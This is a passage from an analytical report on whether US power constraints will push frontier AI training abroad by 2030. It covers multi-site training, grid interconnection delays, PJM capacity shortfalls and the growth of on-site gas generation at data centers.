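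If "several gigawatts per developer" means all of a developer's computing, the premise will almost certainly hold well before 2030, because one more tripling would take OpenAI to nearly 6 GW. But final training runs use only a minority of that power. They took less than a quarter of research and development computing at the companies examined in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, final runs used less than an eighth of its total computing that year.

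The share can be much higher while a run is under way. If a developer did an eighth of its year's computing in a single 100-day run, that run would occupy almost half of the developer's chips. So the yearly average understates how much power a developer needs at one time.

Frontier developers are also only part of the AI industry. OpenAI used roughly 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The five largest American developers, including OpenAI, together had about 3.5 times as much, or between a third and a half of the world total. If the other four split their computing between uses as OpenAI does, research and training at all five takes up about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing, and final training runs take up much less.

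Suppose that American AI data centers could use 100 GW in 2030 but get only 50, a severe shortage. Five developers could still each carry out a 6 GW training run at the same time, using 30 GW and leaving 20 GW for everything else. The 6 GW figure is an estimate for the largest run, and most of the others would be smaller. At 16 GW each, the five runs would need 80 GW, more than the 50 GW available. A national shortage would therefore force training abroad only if runs were near the top of EPRI's range or if developers gave other work priority.

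Developers might well put inference ahead of training, because inference brings in revenue immediately. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn a leading developer tens of billions of dollars a year, so a company short of power might postpone a training run to keep serving customers. But it could also move some inference abroad first, which would free American power for training. Inference can run on many smaller sites, and distance from users hardly matters.

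### Training one model at several sites

A developer that needs 6 GW could draw it from several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes how to spread a 10 GW training run across the eastern United States. The introduction mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed design has 23, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that usually sits idle. A 4,800 km fiber-optic network would connect them.

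Each site would keep a full copy of the model and train on its own share of the data. At every step, each site would calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The sites would then combine their results and all make the same adjustment. Developers already use this method, called data parallelism, within a single data center.

Epoch AI tested the idea on a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At 1.1 billion tokens per step, training would take about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to complete each step in about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed another quarter of a second per step for the sites to exchange results. Even if they stopped calculating during every exchange, the run would take only 5% longer.

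Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber, a small part of that quarter-second. Sending the data takes longer. At 16 bits each, 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 quadrillion bits, which would take about 190 milliseconds to send over a connection carrying 6 quadrillion bits per second. The total is roughly 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

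Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, not counting about $150 billion of computers. The real cost may be higher. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Those deals presumably cover much more than one training network, and even $10 billion would be small next to the cost of the chips.

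No one has publicly reported a training run near this scale. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia has trained a much smaller model, with 340 billion parameters, at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI deliberately tested a difficult case, a run that consists entirely of learning from a fixed body of data. Developers now use much of their training compute to have models practice tasks or generate new training data, which is easier to divide between distant sites.

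The design's power supply is less certain than its network. Epoch AI used the idle gas plants to show that the eastern grid has spare capacity in many places, but it doubts that all of them could supply data centers. Their owners keep them for hours of peak demand, so a data center relying on them would have to use less power then or find another source.

Developers still prefer one large campus where they can get it. With a network of sites, more connections can fail, and the developer needs workers and permits in several states and permission to lay fiber between the sites. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication than long-distance links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to link sites only when one place can't supply enough power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes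 a simpler network for a 10 GW run, with ten sites of about 1 GW each.

OpenAI may have enough power across its US sites for a 6 GW training run before 2030. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate program, including Abilene and six other US sites then under construction, would pass 9 GW by 2029. If those sites open on time and OpenAI can link them, it could split the run among them, so no single site would need 6 GW. That weakens the best reason for choosing the Gulf in particular, which is that Abu Dhabi can offer several gigawatts on a single campus.

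## Why US grid connections are slow and how much capacity is coming

In 2025, a typical new US power plant started operating more than five years after its developer asked to connect it to the grid, while a developer can build a data center in two years or less. This gap is the main evidence for the second premise of the necessity claim, that the US grid can't supply frontier training in time. Grid connection studies cause part of the wait, and grid operators are speeding them up. More of the wait now comes from equipment, permits and local opposition. Many power plants that get through their studies never open.

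### Waiting for a study

*Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, covers power plants' requests to connect to the grid. According to a summary of the July 2026 edition by the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, the median time from a request to a signed connection agreement was well over three years in 2025. In the regions that report this figure, plants took more than five years from the request to start operating.

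At the end of 2025, the queue for grid connections held 2,061 GW of proposed plants and batteries, more than four times the country's average electricity use. Only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. If the same share of the current queue were built, it would add about 270 GW, spread over many years.

Waits have started to fall. The median time from request to operation was 4.8 years in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a data firm that works with the lab on its survey.

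PJM, the largest US grid operator, took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days to complete the three rounds of studies for its first batch of projects under reformed rules, or about 15 months in total, according to its *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The whole batch took about two years, from January 2024 to early 2026, because developers have time between rounds to decide whether to continue. Many withdrew, and the number of projects fell from 306 in the first round to 130 in the third. PJM expects new applications to take one to two years. If they do, studies will no longer be the longest part of building a power plant.

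Data centers go through separate studies, and the evidence on their waits is mostly estimates. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (2026), Graf, PJM's chief economist, wrote that a data center can connect in two to three years. PJM has written that gigawatt-scale demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, while the Foundation for American Innovation estimated that a grid connection takes four to five years. The differences probably come from the sites, since a developer next to a strong substation with spare capacity waits much less than one that needs a new transmission line.

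Utilities can also deliver power later than promised. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a utility that agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then delays until 2029 because transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers won't arrive sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays, even when the developer has put up large deposits. A two-year delay may not be typical, but it is longer than many data centers take to build.

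### Equipment, lines and permits

The wait for the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). Gas turbines have a similar backlog. PJM found that the time needed to develop a standard gas plant had grown from 24 months to 44. Graf estimates that a new power plant takes four to six years or more.

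If transmission lines are late, a region can also have enough power plants but no way to bring their output to its customers. *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein 2025) reported that the area around Baltimore and Washington could import 621 MW less power in an emergency because one high-voltage line, Chanceford–Doubs, was delayed. That reduction is about half the planned size of the Abilene campus.

Permits are the most common reason developers in PJM give for moving their construction dates, accounting for 29% of the causes recorded since 2023, compared with 23% for supply-chain delays. These figures count how often each cause was recorded, so they don't show which adds the most delay. *Construction Metrics* (2026), by the PJM engineer Embert, reports that about 35% of projects' planned dates for producing their first test power had moved in the latest quarter.

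Local opposition can stop a plant from being built. PJM says that developers sometimes still face a contentious local fight after signing a connection agreement. It cites an estimate from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law that developers cancel at least 30% of large wind and solar projects while seeking site approval, largely because of restrictive local rules and community opposition. PJM now considers zoning bans and permit denials the main obstacle to new renewable plants in its region.

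Counties can also refuse to host data centers. That can delay a project, but it leaves the power available for a data center elsewhere. Refusing to host a power plant or transmission line reduces the supply for everyone nearby.

### Plants that win approval and never open

In February 2026, PJM reported that about 57 GW of projects had completed its studies and had signed or been offered a connection agreement. These projects were free to start construction. But since 2020, developers had terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of natural gas. Of 103 GW of projects that signed agreements, only 23 GW were in service in spring 2026, according to E&E News' *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM*.

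Embert's figures for May 2026 show how far the unfinished projects had got:

| Status of projects in PJM | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Engineering and buying equipment | 26.2 GW |
| Under construction | 12.7 GW |
| Under construction, partly in service | 3.2 GW |
| Suspended | 7.6 GW |

More than half of this capacity had not reached construction. Since January, 3.8 GW had moved from engineering into construction, while developers had withdrawn 9.8 GW, including about 1 GW already in the construction phase.

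PJM concludes that permits, equipment and financing, rather than its own studies, are now the main cause of delay. It has an interest in saying so, since critics have long blamed its queue. Its figures support the claim for projects finishing their studies now, but they also show that the old queue did lasting damage. PJM notes that the developer of a plant due to open by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021. Many developers therefore signed their agreements years after planning their projects, when costs had risen.

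They also had little reason to hurry. PJM pays power plants to be available when the grid is short of power, at a price it sets by auction. The price was only $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024. It jumped to $270 for the next year, but a plant that takes four years or more to develop can't open in response before 2028.

PJM connected only 5 MW of new gas capacity in 2024 and none in 2025, when solar made up 90% of the 3,017 MW it connected. By the time of Embert's May report, 940 MW of gas had entered service in 2026, about half of all the capacity PJM had connected that year.

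### Why solar counts for less than gas

A solar plant's rated output is what it produces in strong sun. Grid planners need to know what it will produce when the grid is closest to running out of power. They therefore assign each type of plant a percentage and multiply a plant's rated output by it to get the plant's accredited capacity. PJM bases the percentage on how much an extra megawatt of that type would reduce the risk of a shortage.

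The table compares PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* with its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. Each year runs from June to May.

| Type of plant | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Combined-cycle gas (efficient plants for steady use) | 78% | 75% |
| Gas combustion turbine (simpler plants, mostly for peaks) | 67% | 59% |
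| Battery that lasts four hours | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar with panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

Under the newer ratings, 1 GW of combined-cycle gas counts as 750 MW, while 1 GW of solar counts as 70 MW. PJM's greatest risk is shifting toward winter mornings before or around dawn, when solar plants produce little or nothing. Solar plants in a region also produce during the same hours, so each new one helps less than the last. Gas plants don't get full credit because they break down, and extreme weather can disable many at once.

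Four-hour batteries can cover a four-hour shortage, but once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk is shortages that last longer. PJM expects solar's rating to stay at 7–8% into the early 2040s and onshore wind's to fall to 18%.

On the 2029/30 ratings, the 3,017 MW that PJM connected in 2025 counts as only about 320 MW of accredited capacity, but PJM (2026) expects demand to grow by more than 30 GW between 2024 and 2030, or about 5 GW a year. When local opposition leads a county to block 1 GW of solar, the region loses a lot of clean energy, but on these ratings it loses less capacity in its riskiest hours than if a 100 MW gas plant were cancelled.

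### How far short PJM is

Headroom is what a region has left for new customers:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

PJM's auction of December 2025, for the year starting in June 2027, provides all of the numbers. PJM forecast peak demand of 164,579 MW and wanted a reserve of 20% on top, measured in rated output. That is enough to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. Its plants' accredited capacity averages 77.2% of their rated output, so peak and reserve together require:

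164,579 MW × 1.20 × 0.772 ≈ 152,400 MW of accredited capacity

This is lower than the forecast peak because the peak is in summer, while the ratings mostly reflect winter hours, when demand is somewhat lower but more plants fail.

PJM bought 134,478 MW in the auction, and utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 11,299 MW:

134,478 + 11,299 − 152,400 = −6,623 MW

After PJM subtracted 106 MW for customers who cut their use when prices rise, the shortfall was 6,517 MW, equivalent to more than five campuses the size of Abilene.

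The cap on the price PJM would pay explains little of the shortfall. Only 810 MW of offers were above the cap, so accepting all of them would still have left PJM more than 5.7 GW short. PJM thinks the cap discourages investment in future plants, but no price could have brought in many new plants for the year in question, because the auction took place only 18 months before the year began.

The shortfall was no smaller in the next auction, in July 2026. It was 6,831 MW for the year starting in June 2028, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Supply rose by about 3.4 GW, but new plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW of the capacity that PJM bought. Most of the other added supply came from higher ratings for existing plants, coal plants converting to gas, and plants that had not taken part in the previous auction, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029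 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. The requirement rose by 3.6 GW, also largely because of the new ratings.

PJM writes that a negative number would mean operating with smaller reserves and more risk. It doesn't mean that PJM will run out of power. PJM expects to have 14.7% more rated capacity than peak demand, compared with its target of 20%, so it will have plenty of spare power in most hours. But each new gigawatt of data center demand at the peak adds 0.94 GW to the accredited capacity that PJM needs. Meeting that need would take 1.2 GW of combined-cycle gas or 9.4 GW of solar at the 2028/29 ratings.

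### What the whole country can add by 2030

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues extended the headroom calculation to the whole United States, region by region. They expect the country to add barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. They estimate that headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

The forecast is plausible. About 50 GW of projects from the queue started operating in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi, but that figure is rated output. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more than 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year for the next few years, and less than 10 GW of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. At PJM's ratings, 20 GW of solar, 20 GW of four-hour batteries and 10 GW of gas would provide about 20 GW of accredited capacity, before subtracting retiring plants. Batteries make up more than half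 of that, and they may count for less on other grids. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think additional four-hour batteries now add little on most US grids.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these forecasts because it sells the models behind them. Its article advertises the models as a way to see which equipment makers will gain from on-site power, and a shortage that only on-site power can fill would appeal to that audience. Its figures for PJM match PJM's own, but readers can't check the national totals without access to the models. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that utilities often misjudge how much spare capacity they have and that skilled developers find "hidden" capacity.

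RAND arrived at a much larger number. It estimated in June 2026 that reforms could unlock 92 to 297 GW by 2030:

| Type of reform | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster and better use of grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation, and shifting demand | 11–106 GW |
| Faster permits | 16–54 GW |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW or more |

SemiAnalysis forecasts how much capacity the grid will add on its present course, while RAND estimates how much could be available if governments and grid operators removed obstacles. RAND also includes backup generators and power plants at data centers, which SemiAnalysis treats as alternatives to the grid. These sources and shifting demand make up a third of RAND's upper estimate.

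RAND's totals are probably too high as a forecast because they add up the four rows, even though RAND warns that the reforms depend on one another. For example, faster permits achieve little if a plant then waits years for a connection. Reaching even 92 GW would require progress on several reforms at once in the four years left.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply about 75 to 100 GW of new accredited capacity from 2026 through 2030, but about 240 GW of new data centers. The grid would therefore fall far short even if demand from factories and households did not grow. Adding all of RAND's lower estimate would still leave a gap.

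Frontier training is a much smaller part of that demand. Even five 6 GW runs at once would need 30 GW, less than half of what SemiAnalysis expects the grid to add. AI developers would have to outbid other customers for that power, but they could do so more easily than most because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

### Texas and Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia, in the Dominion zone of PJM, has the world's largest concentration of data centers and is one of the hardest places in the country to add a large one. The zone relies on imported power, and PJM reported in July 2026 that delays to transmission upgrades had significantly affected how much it can import. Even if those upgrades were finished, the rest of PJM would have no surplus accredited capacity to send. PJM first saw data center growth as a local problem in Northern Virginia, but by 2026 the problem had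 spread across the whole PJM region.

Texas has more ways to add power quickly. Its grid operator, ERCOT, signed agreements in 2025 to connect more than 30 GW of new plants and batteries. Developers there can also get permits for on-site gas more easily, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found many developers planning campuses that would generate 5 GW or more of their own power. They regard only a few of those projects as credible, but a few would be enough for several AI developers, since each of the largest training runs in 2030 will probably need 4 to 6 GW.

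ERCOT doesn't hold capacity auctions like PJM's. Plants earn most of their money by selling energy, and high prices in scarce hours are supposed to attract new plants. Texas therefore has no published shortfall like PJM's, but data centers there face a similar physical risk. Much of the new supply is solar and batteries, and in some congested parts of the state, planners give additional solar almost no credit toward dependable capacity needs.

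Texas may also struggle to keep up with its own growth. Many of the requests in its queue for large customers are duplicates or speculative, but ERCOT would be under strain if even a third of them went ahead.

For training, the difference between the two regions matters more than the national average. A bank or cloud provider may have good reasons to stay near its existing sites in Virginia, but a developer training a model can build wherever power is available first. If Virginia is short of power, that developer can look to Texas before Abu Dhabi.

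### Energy, peak capacity or connections

The United States generally has enough energy over the year. PJM's shortfall is in its riskiest hours, and the solar plants that made up most of its additions in 2024 and 2025 produce a lot of energy at other times. Data centers could change this because over 90% of their demand is continuous, which adds to demand at night as well as at the peak. PJM has already reported that its baseload plants, which are meant to run all the time, have less accredited capacity than the lowest hourly demand it forecasts for 2027/28. Part of that gap comes from stricter ratings rather than plant retirements, but more retirements would widen it.

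PJM is short of capacity in the riskiest hours, and by SemiAnalysis's figures, a growing number of regions will be too by 2027. Graf expects PJM's imbalance to last about a decade. This is the most serious shortage for a region as a whole, and new power plants will ease it only slowly.

The grid connection is usually the first constraint an individual data center developer faces. The developer needs a substation, transformers and sometimes a new line before it can draw any power, even when nearby plants are idle. Building more power plants wouldn't shorten the wait for a transformer.

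The second premise is therefore true if it means the grid can't give every planned data center uninterrupted power by 2030. The evidence doesn't show the same for frontier training, which needs much less power and can go to the regions with the shortest waits. A developer also doesn't need the grid to have spare capacity all year if it can reduce its use or generate its own power during the riskiest hours.

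## Generating power on site with natural gas

By mid-2026, US data centers had about 2 GW of their own power plants running and plans for about 88 GW more, most of it fueled by natural gas. These totals come from *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of 59 projects by Thomas, the head of Cleanview, which tracks data centers through permits and satellite photographs. The third premise of the necessity claim is that nothing else in the US can make up for the slow grid. On-site gas is the fastest-growing alternative, so it is the first to test.

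### How a data center runs on its own plant

Gas reaches the site through a pipeline, usually a new branch off a larger one. Generators turn the gas into electricity, which transformers and switchgear carry to the buildings. The developer installs more generators than the computers need, because some will always be broken or under maintenance.

Most new plants also include large batteries. The chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, so the site's demand can jump or drop faster than a gas generator can follow. Even Caterpillar's fast-starting piston engines take about seven seconds to go from zero to full output, while batteries respond in milliseconds. Meta is pairing a 350 MW gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, with 339 MW of batteries, which could run at full output for two hours.

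Most developers intend to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup, though some sites may stay off the grid permanently. Texas now also allows a limited connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe ERCOT rules, in force since July 2026, that let a 1,000 MW campus with new generators of its own connect if it agrees never to draw more than, for example, 100 MW from the grid.

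On-site power suits training particularly well because developers regularly save a model's progress and can resume from the last saved point after a power failure. It can also supply data centers outside Texas and those not used for training. Vantage has run a data center in Northern Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Thomas reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection there.

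### Four kinds of generator

A large combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Utilities prefer these plants because they produce the most electricity from a given amount of gas. Small turbines, many of them derived from aircraft engines, skip the steam stage. Piston engines work like very large truck engines. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

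| Type | Size of one unit | Time from order | Efficiency | Cost per kW | CO2 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbine | About 400 MW | Three years or more, then 1–2 years to install | 55% | $2,000 | 330 kg |
| Small turbine | 15–50 MW | 13 months for Abilene's first ten, installed | 37% | $1,375 | 490 kg |
| Piston engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | 8–19 months for a 2 GW order | 41% | No comparable figure | 440 kg |
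| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW | Under a year planned for 328 MW | 50% | About $2,900, equipment only | 360 kg |

The efficiencies are typical of new equipment, and the carbon dioxide figures are calculated from them. The costs for both kinds of turbine are for complete plants and come from *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), an analysis for Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. The fuel cell cost is less certain because it assumes that a $2.65 billion order by the utility American Electric Power is for a 900 MW project in Wyoming. Thomas thinks this is likely, but the companies haven't confirmed it.

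Small turbines and engines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, but developers use them because they are available sooner. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so a year's delay costs far more than the extra fuel.

### Why large turbines are sold out

Three companies make about 80% of the largest and most efficient turbines. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI, reported in August that their order books stood at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. By then, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

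That date fits the company's production plans. GE Vernova expected to make turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, rising to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If output rises steadily between those years, the company will make about 113 GW from mid-2026 through 2030, so it would finish its August order book in early 2031.

The queue has grown since then. GE Vernova now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year and its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report on the company's third-quarter results. Siemens Energy quotes waits of three years or more, and its executives think strong demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog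 nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026).

Not all of these turbines will go to the customers now in line. More than half of GE Vernova's 116 GW was reserved production slots rather than firm orders. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues have noticed a surge in turbines for resale and warned earlier that orders might be near a temporary peak. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*), and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the US market. But a new factory line takes years to set up, so a developer who orders a large turbine today should not count on it before 2030.

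Data center developers have mostly avoided this queue. Only one of the 59 projects in Thomas's survey plans to use large turbines on site. Caterpillar, which sells engines and small turbines, accounts for a third of the equipment he could identify. GE Vernova accounts for slightly less, mainly small turbines. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW.

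Engines and fuel cells have limits too. Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells, could produce 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 GW by the end of the year. Its deals for three data center projects already total about 3.7 GW, nearly two years of output at the higher rate. Caterpillar's engines are proven, but a 2 GW campus in West Virginia will need about a thousand of them, and no one has run that many at one site. Crusoe, Abilene's developer, has ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has never sold a power generator. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that getting around the shortage of large turbines has been much easier than many people feared. The equipment already running supports that conclusion for projects of a few hundred megawatts, but not yet for projects of several gigawatts.

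### What a 1 GW site would need

Suppose a campus needs 1,000 MW at every moment, and each generator is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the campus needs *k* generators running and has *n*, the chance of having enough is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of:

C(*n*, *j*) × 0.95^*j* × 0.05^(*n* − *j*)

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* generators out of *n*. The table shows how many generators the campus would have to install.

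| Unit | Needed at any moment | Installed for 99% availability | Installed for 99.999% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW turbine | 3 | 5 (2,000 MW) | 7 (2,800 MW) |
| 35 MW turbine | 29 | 34 (1,190 MW) | 39 (1,365 MW) |
| 4.5 MW engine | 223 | 244 (1,098 MW) | 253 (1,139 MW) |

With large turbines, the developer would have to buy twice the capacity it needs even for 99% availability, whereas 10% extra is enough with engines. This is another reason, besides delivery times, that developers choose small units.

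Traditional data centers aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. At 99%, the site can be short of power for up to 88 hours a year. With 34 small turbines, it would be short for about 55 hours, usually by only 20 MW, and the developer could slow or switch off a few computers. Over the year, the site would lose about 0.02% of its energy, worth around $2 million in revenue. Five more turbines would avoid almost all of that loss but cost about $240 million.

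In practice, failures are often correlated, since a pipeline problem could stop every generator at once. Protecting against that takes a separate backup, such as diesel generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that diesel generators would cost about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for this site, and would cut downtime only about tenfold, because human error and slow recovery cause most outages. Many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and are designed for just 99% uptime.

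The amount of gas depends on efficiency. At 40%, about what engines and small turbines achieve, a day at full load takes:

24,000 MWh ÷ 0.40 = 60,000 MWh of gas ≈ 205,000 million Btu ≈ 200 million cubic feet

A combined-cycle plant would need about 145 million cubic feet a day. At the EIA's average price for 2026, $3.48 per million Btu, gas for the less efficient plant would cost about $710,000 a day, or $260 million a year. That is 2–3% of what Thomas estimates the data center would earn.

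### Memphis and Ohio

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, kept adding turbines after its first Memphis data center opened in 2024. By mid-2026 its two data centers there, Colossus 1 and 2, had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running, three quarters of all the on-site power at US data centers. Many of the turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line.

xAI gained time in Mississippi by putting turbines on trailers. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator told the company that such turbines were mobile and temporary, and therefore needed no air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. According to the NAACP, they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, 17 times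 the threshold for stricter federal permit rules.

At the end of October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and ruled that the plant was not a mobile source, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The same court had already rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department has the power to end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

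The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion. A 495 MW data center could earn $5–6 billion in that time. Fines alone might not stop a company from installing turbines first and arguing about permits later, but an order to shut the turbines down could.

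The lawsuit has not ended gas power at Southaven. The company said in July that removing the unpermitted turbines would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). So xAI may lose the argument about its trailer-mounted turbines and still keep a large gas plant. Developers elsewhere now have good reason to get a permit first, which would make it harder to open a site in four months, as xAI did in Memphis.

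Meta took a more conventional approach in New Albany, Ohio, where it hired Williams, a pipeline company, to build two 200 MW gas plants. They were due to open in the third quarter of 2026. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta designed the campus never to connect to PJM's grid. The local utility, AEP Ohio, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023 while it studied about 30 GW of expected demand. It lifted the freeze in July 2025, but data centers must now pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity for 12 years.

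A 2025 Ohio law speeds up such projects by giving on-site plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing, so neighbors may learn of a plant only when construction begins. Meta's 400 MW would be enough for the largest known training runs of 2026, but a 6 GW run would need 15 times as much. New Albany is therefore better evidence that a data center can operate without the grid than that on-site gas can meet the needs of 2030.

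### How much will open by 2030

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast in June 2026 that on-site power would serve well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Other researchers have counted how much capacity exists and how much developers plan:

| Source | What it counts | Running | Under construction | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | On-site power at US data centers | 2 GW | 1.1 GW | 90 GW |
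| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas worldwide, mostly in the US | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants mainly for data centers | Not given | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |

The BloombergNEF figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Thomas's construction figure is the lowest because it covers only power plants where work has begun. Including sites where builders have started on the data center but not on its generators would add about 7 GW. Martos also counts off-site plants that serve a data center.

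The totals are much less reliable than the construction figures. More than half of the projects that Martos links to data centers have no turbine or engine maker listed, and nearly a quarter have no starting year listed. Thomas estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically opened, as quoted in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. Applying that rate to the table gives 27 GW from Thomas's list or 57 GW from Martos's, though some of that capacity might open after 2030.

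Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add 21 GW of data centers this year, so on-site power can supply at most 15% of that. If data center growth is steady, SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 42 GW of new data centers in 2028, and on-site plants would have to supply more than 21 GW of that. But Thomas expects the total running at the end of 2027 to be from 5 GW, if many projects are delayed, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant opens on time.

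A jump to 21 GW in the following year is possible, since engines can arrive within months. But developers would have to install more on-site power in 2028 than in all previous years combined, with equipment that few of them have used at this scale. The share may well pass half eventually, but 2028 looks too early.

S&P Global, a market research company, expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of North American data center demand through the end of the decade, or 26% of new capacity. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies at least 90 GW from 2028 through 2030 alone. The forecasts differ partly because S&P Global expects companies to build fewer data centers. Its percentage implies only 85 to 123 GW of new capacity in total. S&P Global's estimate for on-site power fits the record of past gas projects better.

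Even so, the top of that range would cover the 30 GW that five 6 GW training runs would need, before counting any power from the grid. OpenAI's plans show how one company might reach 6 GW. Its Abilene campus in Texas is due to have about 1 GW of on-site gas generation. Frontier, also in Texas, is due to have 2.58 GW of piston engines, and Jupiter, in New Mexico, 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Together they would have about 6 GW of generators, though somewhat less usable power after allowing for spares. In the spring of 2026, five buildings were under construction at Frontier, while Jupiter's had not yet risen above the ground. Both campuses could be delayed by a year and still open before 2030.

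### Permits, pollution and gas supply

Permitting has already delayed several of these projects. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant that seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion computing contract with Microsoft depend on. But Thomas found that 32 GW of planned on-site power already had permits, more than ten times what he expects to be running at the end of 2026. Developers nationally therefore have plenty of permitted capacity still to build, even though a missing permit can stop an individual project.

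People near the plants have reason to object even when the plants have valid permits. Vantage's closest neighbors in Virginia live a few hundred feet from its turbines, which run day and night and, according to residents, sound like jet engines. Catalysts can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, and fuel cells emit about 92% less than turbines, but both cost money. Oracle switched Jupiter from turbines to fuel cells partly because of local opposition, which suggests that AI companies will pay for cleaner equipment to avoid a long fight.

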